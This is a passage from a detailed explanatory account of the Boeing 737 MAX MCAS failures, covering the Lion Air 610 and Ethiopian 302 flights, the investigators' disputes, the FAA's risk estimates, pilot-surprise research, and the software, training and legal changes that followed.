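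According to KNKT, the third pilot noticed the dive, but the captain diagnosed the problem himself. The flight is good evidence for Boeing's view that a crew could treat an MCAS failure as runaway trim, but not that they could do so within the four seconds Boeing had allowed. The captain made an urgency call to controllers at 14:25:46 UTC, apparently after the third pilot's warning, and the trim stopped at 14:28:08, more than two minutes later. This crew also had an extra pilot, and the captain was free to watch the trim because he had handed over the controls.

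The captain then chose to fly on to Jakarta without an autopilot or autothrottle, a decision that investigators called "highly unusual", FlightGlobal reported. None of the three checklists he had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport.

### What the captain reported

In the maintenance log, the captain wrote that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light for the column's artificial feel system had come on. He left out the stick shaker, which he thought the other faults had caused. He also left out the runaway stabilizer and the crew's use of the cutout switches, which they had returned to normal.

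He gave more detail in a safety report he filed with the airline early the next morning. He wrote that the Speed Trim System was "running to the wrong direction" and suggested that the speed disagreement was the cause. This was a sensible guess for a pilot who had not heard of MCAS. But the report went to Lion Air's safety department, which acknowledged it at about 8:30 a.m., two hours after flight 610 had crashed.

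Working from the log, the engineers in Jakarta flushed part of the left air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that the aircraft passed and released it at 2:30 a.m. KNKT found that only the maintenance tasks for a disagreement between the two vanes would have solved the problem, but the alert that would have directed the engineers to those tasks did not work on this aircraft.

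### Flight 610

Flight 610 took off at 6:20 a.m. with the captain flying. Bloomberg reported in *On Malfunctioning Max, Captain Had the Flu and Copilot Was a Sub* that the captain was ill and the first officer had learned of the assignment only that morning. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the previous flight's problems.

At 6:20, the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. Within 15 seconds the crew also had a takeoff warning and an airspeed disagreement. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return to the airport, but the captain did not answer.

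At 6:21, the altitude readings disagreed as well, and the first officer asked the controller how high they were. The captain called for the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. He then asked the controller for somewhere to hold and reported a "flight control problem", but the controller did not act on the request.

At 6:22, the crew retracted the flaps. MCAS trimmed nose-down for 10 seconds, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain called for the flaps again. Extending them disabled MCAS for more than two and a half minutes, though he had no way of knowing it would.

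**6:23 to 6:25.** The first officer struggled to find the airspeed checklist and at one point told the captain there wasn't one. He found the page 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the captain's first request. Meanwhile, the crew had begun to retract the flaps again, with no recorded discussion. MCAS resumed 10 seconds after the first officer started reading the checklist.

From 6:25 to 6:30, MCAS issued 21 nose-down commands, about one every 15 seconds. The captain countered them with his trim switch and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. The first officer read out the checklist and answered the controllers, who gave the crew six new headings in that time. At 6:28 the captain asked for a Lion Air engineer traveling as a passenger to come to the cockpit.

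At **6:30:48**, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The published excerpts from the recording contain no explanation of what he had been doing with the trim. The first officer trimmed too, but only in short bursts.

At 6:31 the first officer said twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain was asking the controller to keep other traffic clear, and told the first officer it was OK. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The flight data recorder stopped at 6:31:54, exactly a minute after the first officer had said he had control. By then MCAS had issued 26 commands since the second flap retraction.

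The captain's trimming kept the aircraft in the air, but it may have hidden the danger from the first officer, who was busy with the handbook. Each correction worked for only a few seconds, so the captain had little time to work out why he needed another. On the previous flight, the pilot who recognized the problem was not flying the aircraft.

### The nine contributing factors

Indonesian investigators published their final report on 25 October 2019. KNKT listed nine contributing factors:

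1. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions were consistent with industry guidance but wrong.
2. Because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the cockpit effects, reliance on a single sensor seemed acceptable.
3. That reliance made MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.
4. The manuals and training contained no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for pilots to respond.
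5. The alert for a disagreement between the vanes did not work, so crews and engineers lacked an important clue.
6. The repair shop miscalibrated the replacement vane and did not notice.
7. Investigators could not establish that the engineer in Denpasar had tested the vane properly.
8. The previous captain's log entry did not mention the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer procedure.
9. The crew of flight 610 did not manage the alarms, MCAS commands and radio calls effectively.

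The ninth factor was partly due to the difficulty of the situation. But investigators also blamed weaknesses in manual flying, use of checklists and communication that "had previously been identified during training", in the wording reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Instructors had noted in 2016 that the first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand, and in 2017 that the captain needed to work better with other crew, though both men had passed their most recent checks. The instructors' comments fit what happened, but it is hard to say how unusual they were without comparable pilots' records.

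Investigators also said Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, and 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*.

FOX 13 Seattle's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reported that an investigator said the crash might not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent. That may be true of flight 610, but the factors did not all matter equally to other MAX flights. The first five applied to most or all MAX aircraft, so although better maintenance would have kept this vane off this aircraft, it would not have protected the rest of the fleet from a vane that failed in some other way.

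Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times that the report confirmed Boeing's failure to ensure a safe design and the FAA's failure to catch it.

### Two notices that did not name MCAS

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash. The bulletin did not name MCAS, but it warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the trim system push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could stop this with their trim switches, but it might start again five seconds after they let go. Boeing told them to follow the existing runaway stabilizer procedure and use both cutout switches.

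The bulletin still gave pilots the most useful facts about the failure, including that the nose-down trim could repeat, unlike in an ordinary stabilizer runaway. It also listed nine possible signs, among them the stick shaker and disagreeing speed and altitude readings. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticized Boeing for not warning pilots that several of these signs could appear at once and confuse them.

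The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day with an almost identical list. It warned of repeated nose-down trim and "possible impact with terrain", but it too left out MCAS, which an earlier draft had named. When Congress later asked about this, Stephen Dickson, by then the FAA's administrator, wrote that an unfamiliar name could have confused crews in an emergency. He said the agency wanted pilots to recognize a runaway stabilizer, not try to troubleshoot MCAS.

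The name MCAS was unfamiliar only because Boeing had left it out of the manual with the FAA's approval. Although it is reasonable to want pilots to act in flight before working out the cause, they would read the directive on the ground, where they had time to learn a new term. Mica Endsley, the human-factors specialist, told the Committee that the directive gave pilots too little understanding of MCAS and required no training on it. She also thought the long list of signs did too little to help them tell an MCAS failure from other problems.

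### Boeing names the system

On 10 November, Boeing sent a message to all its 737 customers that finally described MCAS by name. It explained what activated the system, how far and how fast the system moved the stabilizer, and that it could activate repeatedly. Boeing wrote that many airlines had asked for this information. Most MAX pilots and airlines had not known until then that MCAS existed, and within days newspapers reported that Boeing had not told them.

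Boeing officials met leaders of the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines' 15,000 pilots, in Fort Worth on 27 November. The union recorded the meeting. One official described MCAS as "a little bit of software" that changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. He also argued that the procedure for a runaway stabilizer was the same whatever the cause. A union representative replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

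The pilots wanted to know about software that could move a major control surface against their wishes. Boeing correctly told them which switches to use, but did not explain how they were supposed to recognize the failure.

Fifteen weeks before the second crash, the officials said they were considering changes, including limiting MCAS to one activation, and thought a fix might take about six weeks. One of them said the only thing worse than a tragedy like this would be another one. The officials did not mention the slow reaction in the 2012 simulator test, and it is unclear whether they knew about it.

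### The FAA's risk estimate

On 3 December, FAA staff estimated how dangerous it would be to leave MCAS unchanged. They used the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a standard way of predicting how many accidents a known fault will cause. A review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office considered the analysis on 11 December.

The staff assumed that:

- the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and have a life of about 30 years;
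- pilots would have the emergency directive, but Boeing would not change MCAS;
- one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation;
- each crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

The estimate was more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, or about one crash every two years. If one failure in 100 led to a crash, 15 crashes would mean about 1,500 false activations, or 50 a year.

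If one in 10 pilots failed to respond correctly, rather than one in 100, the same method would predict about 150 crashes. The Committee considered the one-in-100 figure far too optimistic, given that one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly. The FAA also had more direct evidence from the two crews that had faced the failure in service, one of which had lost the aircraft. Two flights are too few to give a reliable rate, and neither crew had seen the directive, but the outcomes gave little reason to expect 99 crews in 100 to respond correctly.

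### Why the MAX kept flying

The FAA did not intend to leave MCAS unchanged for 30 years. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and relied on the directive until then. A rough calculation shows why the risk over those seven months could have looked acceptable. It spreads the 15 crashes evenly over the fleet's life and uses the 387 MAX aircraft in service by March 2019:

- Total flying over the fleet's life: 4,800 aircraft × 30 years = 144,000 aircraft-years
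- Crash rate: 15 ÷ 144,000 = about 1 per 9,600 aircraft-years
- Flying before the fix: 387 aircraft × 7/12 of a year = about 226 aircraft-years
- Expected crashes before the fix: 226 ÷ 9,600 = about 0.024

This is about a 1-in-40 chance of another crash before July. The true figure under the FAA's assumptions would be somewhat higher, because the fleet would take years to reach 4,800 aircraft. If one pilot in 10 failed, the chance would rise to about 1 in 5. The case for letting the MAX fly therefore relied on the same confidence in pilots that Boeing had when it designed MCAS.

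Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended that confidence in a December 2019 interview with the Committee's staff. The staff asked whether he had seen serious red flags in what the agency learned after the Lion Air crash, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and the lack of a risk assessment for its redesign. He said he had not, because the cockpit's design philosophy was based on pilots intervening. In a February 2019 briefing to the Committee's leaders, he and other FAA officials had described the crash as a "one-off".

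Dickson gave Congress another reason at a December 2019 hearing, saying the FAA had not known the root cause of the crash. He later wrote that the agency knew after the accident that a faulty vane had triggered MCAS, and had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive. The full investigation took another year, but the FAA knew enough in November 2018 to identify the hazard.

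It is unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details, and the agency declined to give the Committee its internal communications about the estimate. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, all with the original MCAS.

### The proposal for Level A training

On 13 December 2018, two days after the review board's meeting, the FAA told Boeing to propose pilot training for the revised MCAS the company was developing. Boeing replied on 30 January 2019 that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual and the table of differences between the NG and the MAX were still valid. It proposed Level A training, which pilots could complete by reading a handout, and presented this largely as a response to questions from airlines.

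Three months after the Lion Air crew died without knowing what was moving their stabilizer, Boeing wrote that MCAS did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". Under the FAA's guidance, a difference that meets this description needs no training.

The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate the proposal, but the chair of the board responsible for MAX training reminded Boeing that it had originally described MCAS as operating "way" outside normal flight. Level A was suitable only if a pilot could skip or forget the information without making the flight less safe, and the chair was not convinced this was true of MCAS. Boeing would be going ahead "at risk", meaning the FAA might still reject Level A. The two sides planned to test the proposal in simulators in Miami on 13 March, which turned out to be the day the FAA grounded the fleet.

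## Ethiopian Airlines 302 and the dispute over the pilots' part

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, three days before the planned simulator session in Miami. Unlike the Lion Air crews, its pilots had written instructions for an MCAS failure. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. The fullest account of the flight is EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators.

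### The six minutes

The aircraft lifted off at 8:38 a.m. About ten seconds later, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right reading peaked at 15.3. The captain's stick shaker started and continued almost to the end of the flight. His speed and altitude displays began to read too low.

The captain lowered the nose and tried twice to engage the autopilot, but both attempts failed. "What's going on?" he asked in Amharic, and the first officer did not answer. The third attempt worked, at about 1,000 feet above the ground, but the false angle-of-attack reading had corrupted the autopilot's minimum speed. That minimum was higher than the speed on the captain's display, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. The aircraft stopped climbing and began to descend, and after 32 seconds the autopilot disconnected.

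Meanwhile the captain had called for the flaps to be retracted. By 8:40:00 the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off, so MCAS could act. It issued four commands before the crash. The cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, with zero at the nose-down end.

| MCAS command | Stabilizer movement | What the pilots did next |
|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | 4.6 to 2.1 units | The captain trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 |
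| 8:40:22 | 2.3 to about 0.4 | The captain trimmed for 9 seconds, back to 2.3, and the first officer used the cutout switches |
| 8:40:43 | None, because the trim motor had no power | Both pilots pulled on their columns |
| 8:43:21 | 2.3 to 1.0 | Both pilots pulled, without trimming |

The first officer had suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed at once. For the next two and a half minutes they held the nose up with an average pull of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both men pulled and sank when only one did, but the first officer also had to work the radio.

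The engines stayed at takeoff thrust. At 8:41:21 the aircraft passed 340 knots, its maximum operating speed, and an overspeed warning sounded while the stick shaker was still active. The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and reported a few seconds later that it was not.

The pilots asked controllers for a course back to the airport. At 8:43 the captain said the pitch was "not enough" and then said "put them up". The cockpit recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches. The flight recorder then registered two short nose-up trim commands, which it could do only if both switches were back in their normal position. Five seconds after the second, MCAS issued its last command. The aircraft pitched more than 40 degrees nose-down and hit a field at about 500 knots.

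The crew therefore used the switches that Boeing and the FAA had told them to use. They restored the power, against instructions, only after trimming by hand had failed.

### Why the trim wheel would not turn

The trim wheel turns a long screw that tilts the stabilizer. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that pulling back on the column makes it harder to wind in nose-up trim, because the air pushing on the raised elevators puts an opposing load on the screw. Lemme wrote on his blog, Satcom Guru (2019), that a pilot who doesn't release the column will meet high opposing forces at the wheel.

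On flight 302 the captain could not release the control column, because the nose would have dropped. Boeing's training manual said that heavy air loads might require both pilots to turn the manual trim wheel, but the captain needed both hands on the column and often needed the first officer's help with it too.

The job was also long. The wheel needs 15 turns to move the stabilizer by one unit, and the aircraft was 2.7 units out of trim when the first officer tried it. The electric motor would have done the same work at about 0.2 units a second:

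- By hand: 2.7 × 15 = 40.5 turns
- By electric trim: 2.7 ÷ 0.2 = 13.5 seconds

Boeing had a test rig that reproduced the forces on the wheel, but at 340 knots it went no further than 1.5 units of mistrim.

Speed increased the load, because the force of the air on a surface at a given angle grows with the square of the speed. At 340 knots it is about 2.4 times what it is at 220 knots ((340 ÷ 220)² ≈ 2.4). The Ethiopian investigators, however, blamed the pull on the column, not the speed. In their tests, with the same mistrim and a captain pulling back, even one turn of the trim wheel was extremely difficult at either speed, according to the analysis reprinted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The tests are good evidence that slowing down alone would not have been enough, but speed still mattered, because a slower aircraft would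 also have needed less pull to hold its nose up.

The false angle-of-attack reading also led to the high speed. After takeoff the autothrottle normally reduces thrust for the climb. But the false reading had made the left airspeed disagree with the right, so the flight management computer stopped sending valid thrust commands, and the crew received no alert about this. On the captain's display, red and black stripes covered the whole speed scale. With the stick shaker going, he could easily have read them as a warning that he was too slow. Reducing thrust would also have tended to lower the nose, because thrust from engines under the wing helps to hold it up.

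Pilots of the 737-200 were once taught a "roller coaster" technique for turning the trim wheel when the load on it was too heavy. Boeing training material from 1982 told them to let the column go forward, wind the wheel quickly while the load was off, pull up again and repeat. A 1975 Boeing document had called this the "least desirable" method. The Air Current found that Boeing had left the detailed instructions out of manuals for every later generation of the 737. A US crew tried the technique in a simulator, and AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* reported that it might have helped. But it requires height, and flight 302 was only a little over 3,000 feet above the runway when the overspeed warning began.

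Leaving the power off was also unsafe. The Ethiopian investigators tried to land an aircraft in a simulator with this much mistrim and the switches at cutout, and failed. The captain had a sound reason to want electric trim back, but he then pressed the trim switch twice for about a second each time, when he needed to hold it for roughly 13 seconds.

### What the crew had been told

Ethiopian Airlines sent Boeing's November 2018 bulletin and the FAA's directive to its pilots through Logipad, a document system on their tablets. The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, objected that this gave the airline no way to check that pilots had read and understood them. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* pointed out that regulators had ordered airlines to pass on instructions but had not required formal training. The captain had passed checks in a MAX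 simulator on 30 September and 1 October 2018, four weeks before the Lion Air crash.

The instructions probably did help, although a comparison of two flights is weak evidence. The first officer, who had 361 flight hours, named the cutout switches 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer, amid several alarms. The Lion Air crew that landed safely was experienced but had never heard of the problem, and took more than two minutes to stop the trimming.

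He turned to the cutout switches too early, though. The bulletin noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting power to the trim motor. The runaway stabilizer checklist, which they had practiced, omitted that step. This makes sense for an ordinary runaway, since the trim switches may not stop it. But the trim switches always overrode MCAS, so the best response was to hold the trim switch until the column was light and only then cut the power. The bulletin did warn that the stabilizer could reach its limit unless pilots "counteracted completely" what the system had done, as quoted in SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. It did not describe how hard the wheel would be to turn if they fell short.

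Other wording may have misled the captain. Boeing wrote that its bulletin concerned a vane failure "that can occur during manual flight only". The unwanted trim occurs only in manual flight, but a vane can fail at any time. The Ethiopian investigators suggested that the captain kept trying the autopilot because he thought it would make the trouble disappear. This is speculation, as he did not give his reasons on the recording. They also offered another explanation, that Boeing's training manual recommended using automatic systems to reduce workload in an emergency. The FAA's directive did not say that MCAS operated only with the flaps up, so the crew had no reason to delay retracting them.

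The airline had found the guidance unclear and asked Boeing which checklist should come first. On 3 December 2018, Boeing repeated that pilots should use the cutout switches if the stabilizer moved without a command while they had signs of a false angle-of-attack reading. The Ethiopian investigators thought this did not answer the question, while the NTSB called it specific guidance. It was specific about what to do once the stabilizer moved, but MCAS did nothing for the first 76 seconds after the stick shaker started, and during that time the crew had to choose among other procedures.

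According to The Seattle Times' *Two tragic flights, 12 problems* (2019), the pilots in the second crash "tried to follow instructions". Knowing about the fault let them identify it, but to recover they also needed to know how much to trim before using the cutout switches, what would happen to the manual trim wheel if they didn't, and they needed practice with the procedure under load.

### The investigators' disagreement

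The Ethiopian report gave one probable cause, which was that MCAS, acting on a false angle-of-attack reading, repeatedly commanded the nose down until the aircraft was unrecoverable. Its ten contributing factors all concerned the design of the MAX or Boeing's training and information. The NTSB and the BEA, which had both taken part in the investigation, thought the report did not adequately address the pilots' part in the accident and published their objections. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) called this a rare disagreement among agencies working on the same accident.

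Neither agency disputed the role of MCAS. The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's "inadequate use of manual electric trim and management of thrust" and argued that correct use of existing procedures would have saved the aircraft. It also wanted the airline's failure to prepare its pilots listed as a contributing factor.

The BEA concentrated on the time before MCAS activated. When the stick shaker activates, pilots are supposed to follow a memorized stall procedure that begins with disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle. When the airspeed readings disagree, they are supposed to follow a second memorized procedure, which begins the same way and then sets a fixed nose angle and 80 percent thrust while the flaps are out. The captain lowered the nose but left the autothrottle on and tried three times to engage the autopilot. The BEA also found that the pilots discussed very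 little with each other, and it thought the events had overwhelmed the first officer.

The agencies also disagreed about what the pilots could see. Ethiopia's investigators treated the messages warning that speed and altitude readings disagreed as if they had not appeared. The flight recorder does not store these messages, but the NTSB and the BEA said the conditions for both existed, and simulator tests confirmed when they should have come on. Because neither pilot mentioned the messages, the BEA concluded that neither had noticed them. This seems the most likely explanation, and it suggests weaknesses both in the crew's scan of the instruments and in Boeing's assumption that such messages would guide pilots to the right checklist.

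Both agencies accused the Ethiopians of removing parts of the cockpit transcript. According to the NTSB, the international team had agreed on the original transcript, and the Ethiopians then changed it on their own. The changes make it harder for outsiders to judge how the two pilots worked together. The Ethiopian report also linked to the agencies' comments instead of printing them, and the NTSB complained that the link led to an outdated version.

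The investigators also disagreed about why the vane had failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed a manufacturing defect in the wiring that cut power to the vane's heater. They pointed to earlier trouble on the four-month-old aircraft, including erratic altitude readings, uncommanded rolling under autopilot and a faulty auxiliary power unit. The NTSB and the BEA believed that something, most likely a bird, had broken the vane off. Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor, found that the recorded data fit earlier cases in which birds had broken vanes and did not fit any internal failure.

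Collins had an interest in clearing its product, but a bird strike explains more of the evidence. A blow that tore off the vane and broke its heater wires would explain both the sudden jump in the reading and the anti-ice warning that followed within seconds. The loss of heating alone does not obviously explain a jump to 74.5 degrees in less than a second. Searchers found no bird, but according to the NTSB they looked eight days later and did not cover the area beneath where the reading went wrong.

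### The argument over airmanship

William Langewiesche, a journalist and pilot, made the best-known case against the crews in *The New York Times Magazine* in September 2019. The Independent quoted him as calling both crashes "a textbook failure of airmanship". He argued that the pilots had failed to recognize a variant of a simple runaway trim and had flown too fast at low altitude without throttling back.

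The flight data give this argument considerable support. The thumb switches always overrode MCAS, and the captain of Lion Air 610 used them to hold his altitude through 21 MCAS commands. On flight 302, about 13 more seconds of nose-up trim before the cutout would have left the aircraft roughly in trim, with MCAS disabled for the rest of the flight. The crew could have prevented much of the excess speed by disconnecting the autothrottle, as their ordinary procedures required, and this took no knowledge of MCAS. If they had left the flaps out while they worked through the alarms, MCAS would have stayed inactive.

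Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, replied in the same magazine. In his *Letter to the Editor* (2019), he agreed that pilots must master their aircraft and that poor training and inexperience are worldwide problems. But he wrote that these problems did not excuse a fatally flawed design, and called blaming the pilots an "age-old aviation canard".

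In June, Sullenberger told a House hearing that he had re-created the failure in a simulator and that it had startled and confused him, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. His account makes it harder to claim that any competent pilot would have found the problem simple, though it is only one pilot's impression and he knew the failure was coming.

Daniel Carey, president of the Allied Pilots Association, told the same hearing that Boeing's zeal to minimize training costs had contributed to design errors and inadequate training (Fortune (2019)). He called the lack of robust training for an MCAS failure the "final fatal mistake", according to WJCT's *Pilots Criticize Boeing, Saying 737 Max ‘Should Never Have Been Approved’*. His union had an interest in defending pilots.

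A columnist for the magazine Flying compared Langewiesche's article with Sullenberger's reply and sided with Sullenberger. The columnist reasoned that nobody can predict how people will react to a cascade of cockpit emergencies, so manufacturers and regulators have to allow for the limits of real pilots.

Much of this dispute is about two separate questions: whether the pilots could have saved the aircraft, and whether the design was acceptable. Better flying would probably have saved flight 302, and perhaps Lion Air 610, but that does not excuse a design whose safety depended on every crew flying that well. Three crews are known to have faced the failure in airline service, and two of them lost the aircraft.

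### Experiments on surprise

Years before the crashes, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots were required to practice regularly: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. In their study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), each pilot faced these emergencies both as they were usually presented in training and at less predictable moments. The pilots responded correctly and much alike to the familiar versions, but when the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots.

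Annemarie Landman and colleagues found something similar in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots practiced a set sequence for recovering from a stall and, soon afterward, faced one stall they expected and one they did not. They had more difficulty following the sequence when the stall surprised them.

Both samples were small, and a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real emergency. Neither experiment involved a runaway stabilizer, so the results cannot show how likely a MAX crew would be to fail. They still add to the doubts about Boeing's four-second figure, because surprise widened the differences between pilots in Casner's study.

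In the 1980s Earl Wiener, who studied pilots on the first airliners with computerized cockpits, reported that they often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods later tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated 737 flight management system and found gaps in their understanding of the system, which showed up mainly in unusual, time-critical situations. *Automation Surprises* (1997), which they wrote with Charles Billings, describes how such gaps combine with poor feedback from the machine, so that the automation does something the pilot doesn't expect and often the first sign is that the aircraft behaves strangely.

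All these pilots knew that the system existed and had trained on it. The first Lion Air captain did not know about MCAS and blamed the Speed Trim System. He still found the cutout switches, so ignorance of MCAS did not make recovery impossible. But a pilot who does not know about a system has to work out that something unknown is at fault before choosing a response, and surprise makes even practiced responses unreliable.

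Training can reduce the effect. In another simulator study, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman's group found that pilots who had practiced with varied, unpredictable problems handled a new one better than pilots who had practiced in a predictable order. But instructors can build such exercises only around failures they know about, and until November 2018 the airlines' instructors knew no more about MCAS than their pilots did.

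## What changed in the software, the training and the law

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after listing seven faults that Boeing and its suppliers had to correct. Five were in the software, one was the difficulty crews had in recognizing the failure, and one was the maintenance of the vanes. Boeing had to keep MCAS because without it the control column still felt lighter in some maneuvers than FAA rules allow, and Boeing had not offered another way to meet those rules.

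### The revised MCAS

MCAS had relied on a single angle-of-attack vane, so Boeing changed the software to make each flight control computer compare the readings from both vanes. MCAS can no longer act on the readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, a margin that allows for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The Lion Air vane was wrong by 21 degrees and the Ethiopian one by nearly 60, so either error would have stopped MCAS from acting. The software also filters out false readings that swing back and forth.

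When the angle-of-attack vanes disagree, MCAS stays off and a Speed Trim failure message appears, but the pilots don't need to do anything. Losing MCAS this way is tolerable because Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's stall behavior with and without it and found that the aircraft met the rules either way.

Boeing also changed MCAS so that it activates only if the measured angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand. On both accident flights, the false reading was already above the threshold by then, so this change alone would probably have kept MCAS from moving the stabilizer.

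Boeing ended the repeated commands by removing the reset that followed every use of the trim switch. MCAS can now issue only one command, of at most 2.5 degrees, each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. If the pilot trims, MCAS pauses and can then use only what remains of that command. It cannot issue another until the angle has fallen well below the threshold. A pilot who undid 60 percent of a full command would be left with one degree of mistrim, whereas the old software would have kept adding to it until the stabilizer reached its stop.

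The last change limited how far the software can move the stabilizer. The old MCAS added its increment regardless of the stabilizer's position. The new software disables both MCAS and Speed Trim once the stabilizer passes a reference position, which leaves the pilot enough elevator to control the aircraft with the column alone.

MCAS can now activate falsely only if both angle-of-attack vanes are wrong by similar amounts, and it would then make a single limited command. The MAX still has only two vanes, so comparing them can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. After the 2020 repairs, a bad vane could still set off the stick shaker or corrupt one pilot's speed and altitude displays.

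### Removing the need for a quick reaction

Because one Lion Air crew had landed safely, the FAA concluded in November 2018 that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could handle it with existing procedures. By 2020 the agency was applying a much stricter test, under which safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out a procedure.

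The new test showed that an extremely unlikely failure inside a flight control computer, unrelated to the vanes, could also drive the stabilizer, and that the pilots would have had to step in quickly. Boeing made the two computers monitor each other's trim commands so that they could detect and stop incorrect ones. The FAA then concluded that no failure of the Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS, required exceptional skill or immediate action from the pilots.

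This matters more than any of the individual limits on MCAS, because the argument that the aircraft was safe no longer relied on the four-second assumption. It also makes the Senate staff's charge that Boeing had influenced the FAA's simulator tests of reaction times less serious. If the charge is true, it damages confidence in the review, but the repaired design depends much less on how quickly pilots react.

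Every MAX now also has a working AOA Disagree alert, a cockpit message that the two angle-of-attack vanes give different readings. The Lion Air aircraft lacked it. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

Collins, the sensor's manufacturer, added an independent final check to its repair manual to catch a miscalibration like the one in Florida. Before any grounded MAX flew again, its operator had to test both vanes with a fixture that held them at known positions. Boeing also separated wires in the trim system after determining that the old layout broke FAA rules.

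Boeing tested the manual trim wheel but did not redesign it. It measured how hard pilots could turn a mock-up and compared this with the forces predicted by a simulator, which it had checked in flight. Boeing showed that the wheel met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. Flight 302 had already passed that speed when its first officer tried the wheel, so the result is not evidence that he could have turned it. Future crews are protected mainly by keeping the stabilizer from getting so far out of trim.

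### Simulators after all

Boeing abandoned Level B training in January 2020, when it recommended simulator training for MAX pilots. The FAA made simulator training a condition of the aircraft's return, The Washington Times (2020) reported. The new requirements explicitly covered MCAS and changes to the autopilot, and US airline pilots had to complete them before flying the MAX. The FAA also reviewed each US airline's training program, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

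Boeing wrote or revised eight emergency procedures, including those for a runaway stabilizer, unreliable airspeed and disagreeing angle-of-attack vanes. Regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the proposed training in London in September 2020. Boeing and the FAA also evaluated the redesign in simulators, using both airline crews and Boeing pilots, chosen to represent a range of experience. These evaluations were a better basis than the 2012 test for judging how ordinary pilots would respond, although the crews knew they were taking part in an evaluation.

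The FAA itself made every compliance finding on the redesign, whereas in 2017 it had let Boeing approve corrections to the safety analysis that covered MCAS. More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review of the redesign.

### What Canada and Europe added

Canada's regulator argued that the stick shaker's constant noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to keep flying safely. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), Canada required the company to add a switch for turning off a false warning.

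The European regulator, EASA, lifted its own ban in January 2021. It explicitly allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker and temporarily prohibited using the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches. It also got Boeing to commit to making the aircraft more resistant to vane failures.

Both regulators were dealing with a problem that the new MCAS software did not fix. The stick shaker had added to the confusion on all three flights on which MCAS failed, and a crew with a faulty vane would still have had to work through a long checklist while the shaker rattled.

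### The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions address what went wrong with MCAS.

Manufacturers of airliners must now give the FAA the design details, purpose and failure modes of any system that can control the aircraft or change its flight path without a command from the crew. They must also report changes made during certification and any later information that would materially alter their submissions. The duty depends on what a system does, so under these rules Boeing could not have avoided disclosing MCAS by presenting it as an addition to Speed Trim. Boeing would also have had to report the March 2016 redesign.

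The Act also requires the FAA to ensure that the manuals describe such systems and tell pilots how to respond when one fails. Under this rule, the agency could not have agreed to Forkner's request to remove MCAS from the manuals.

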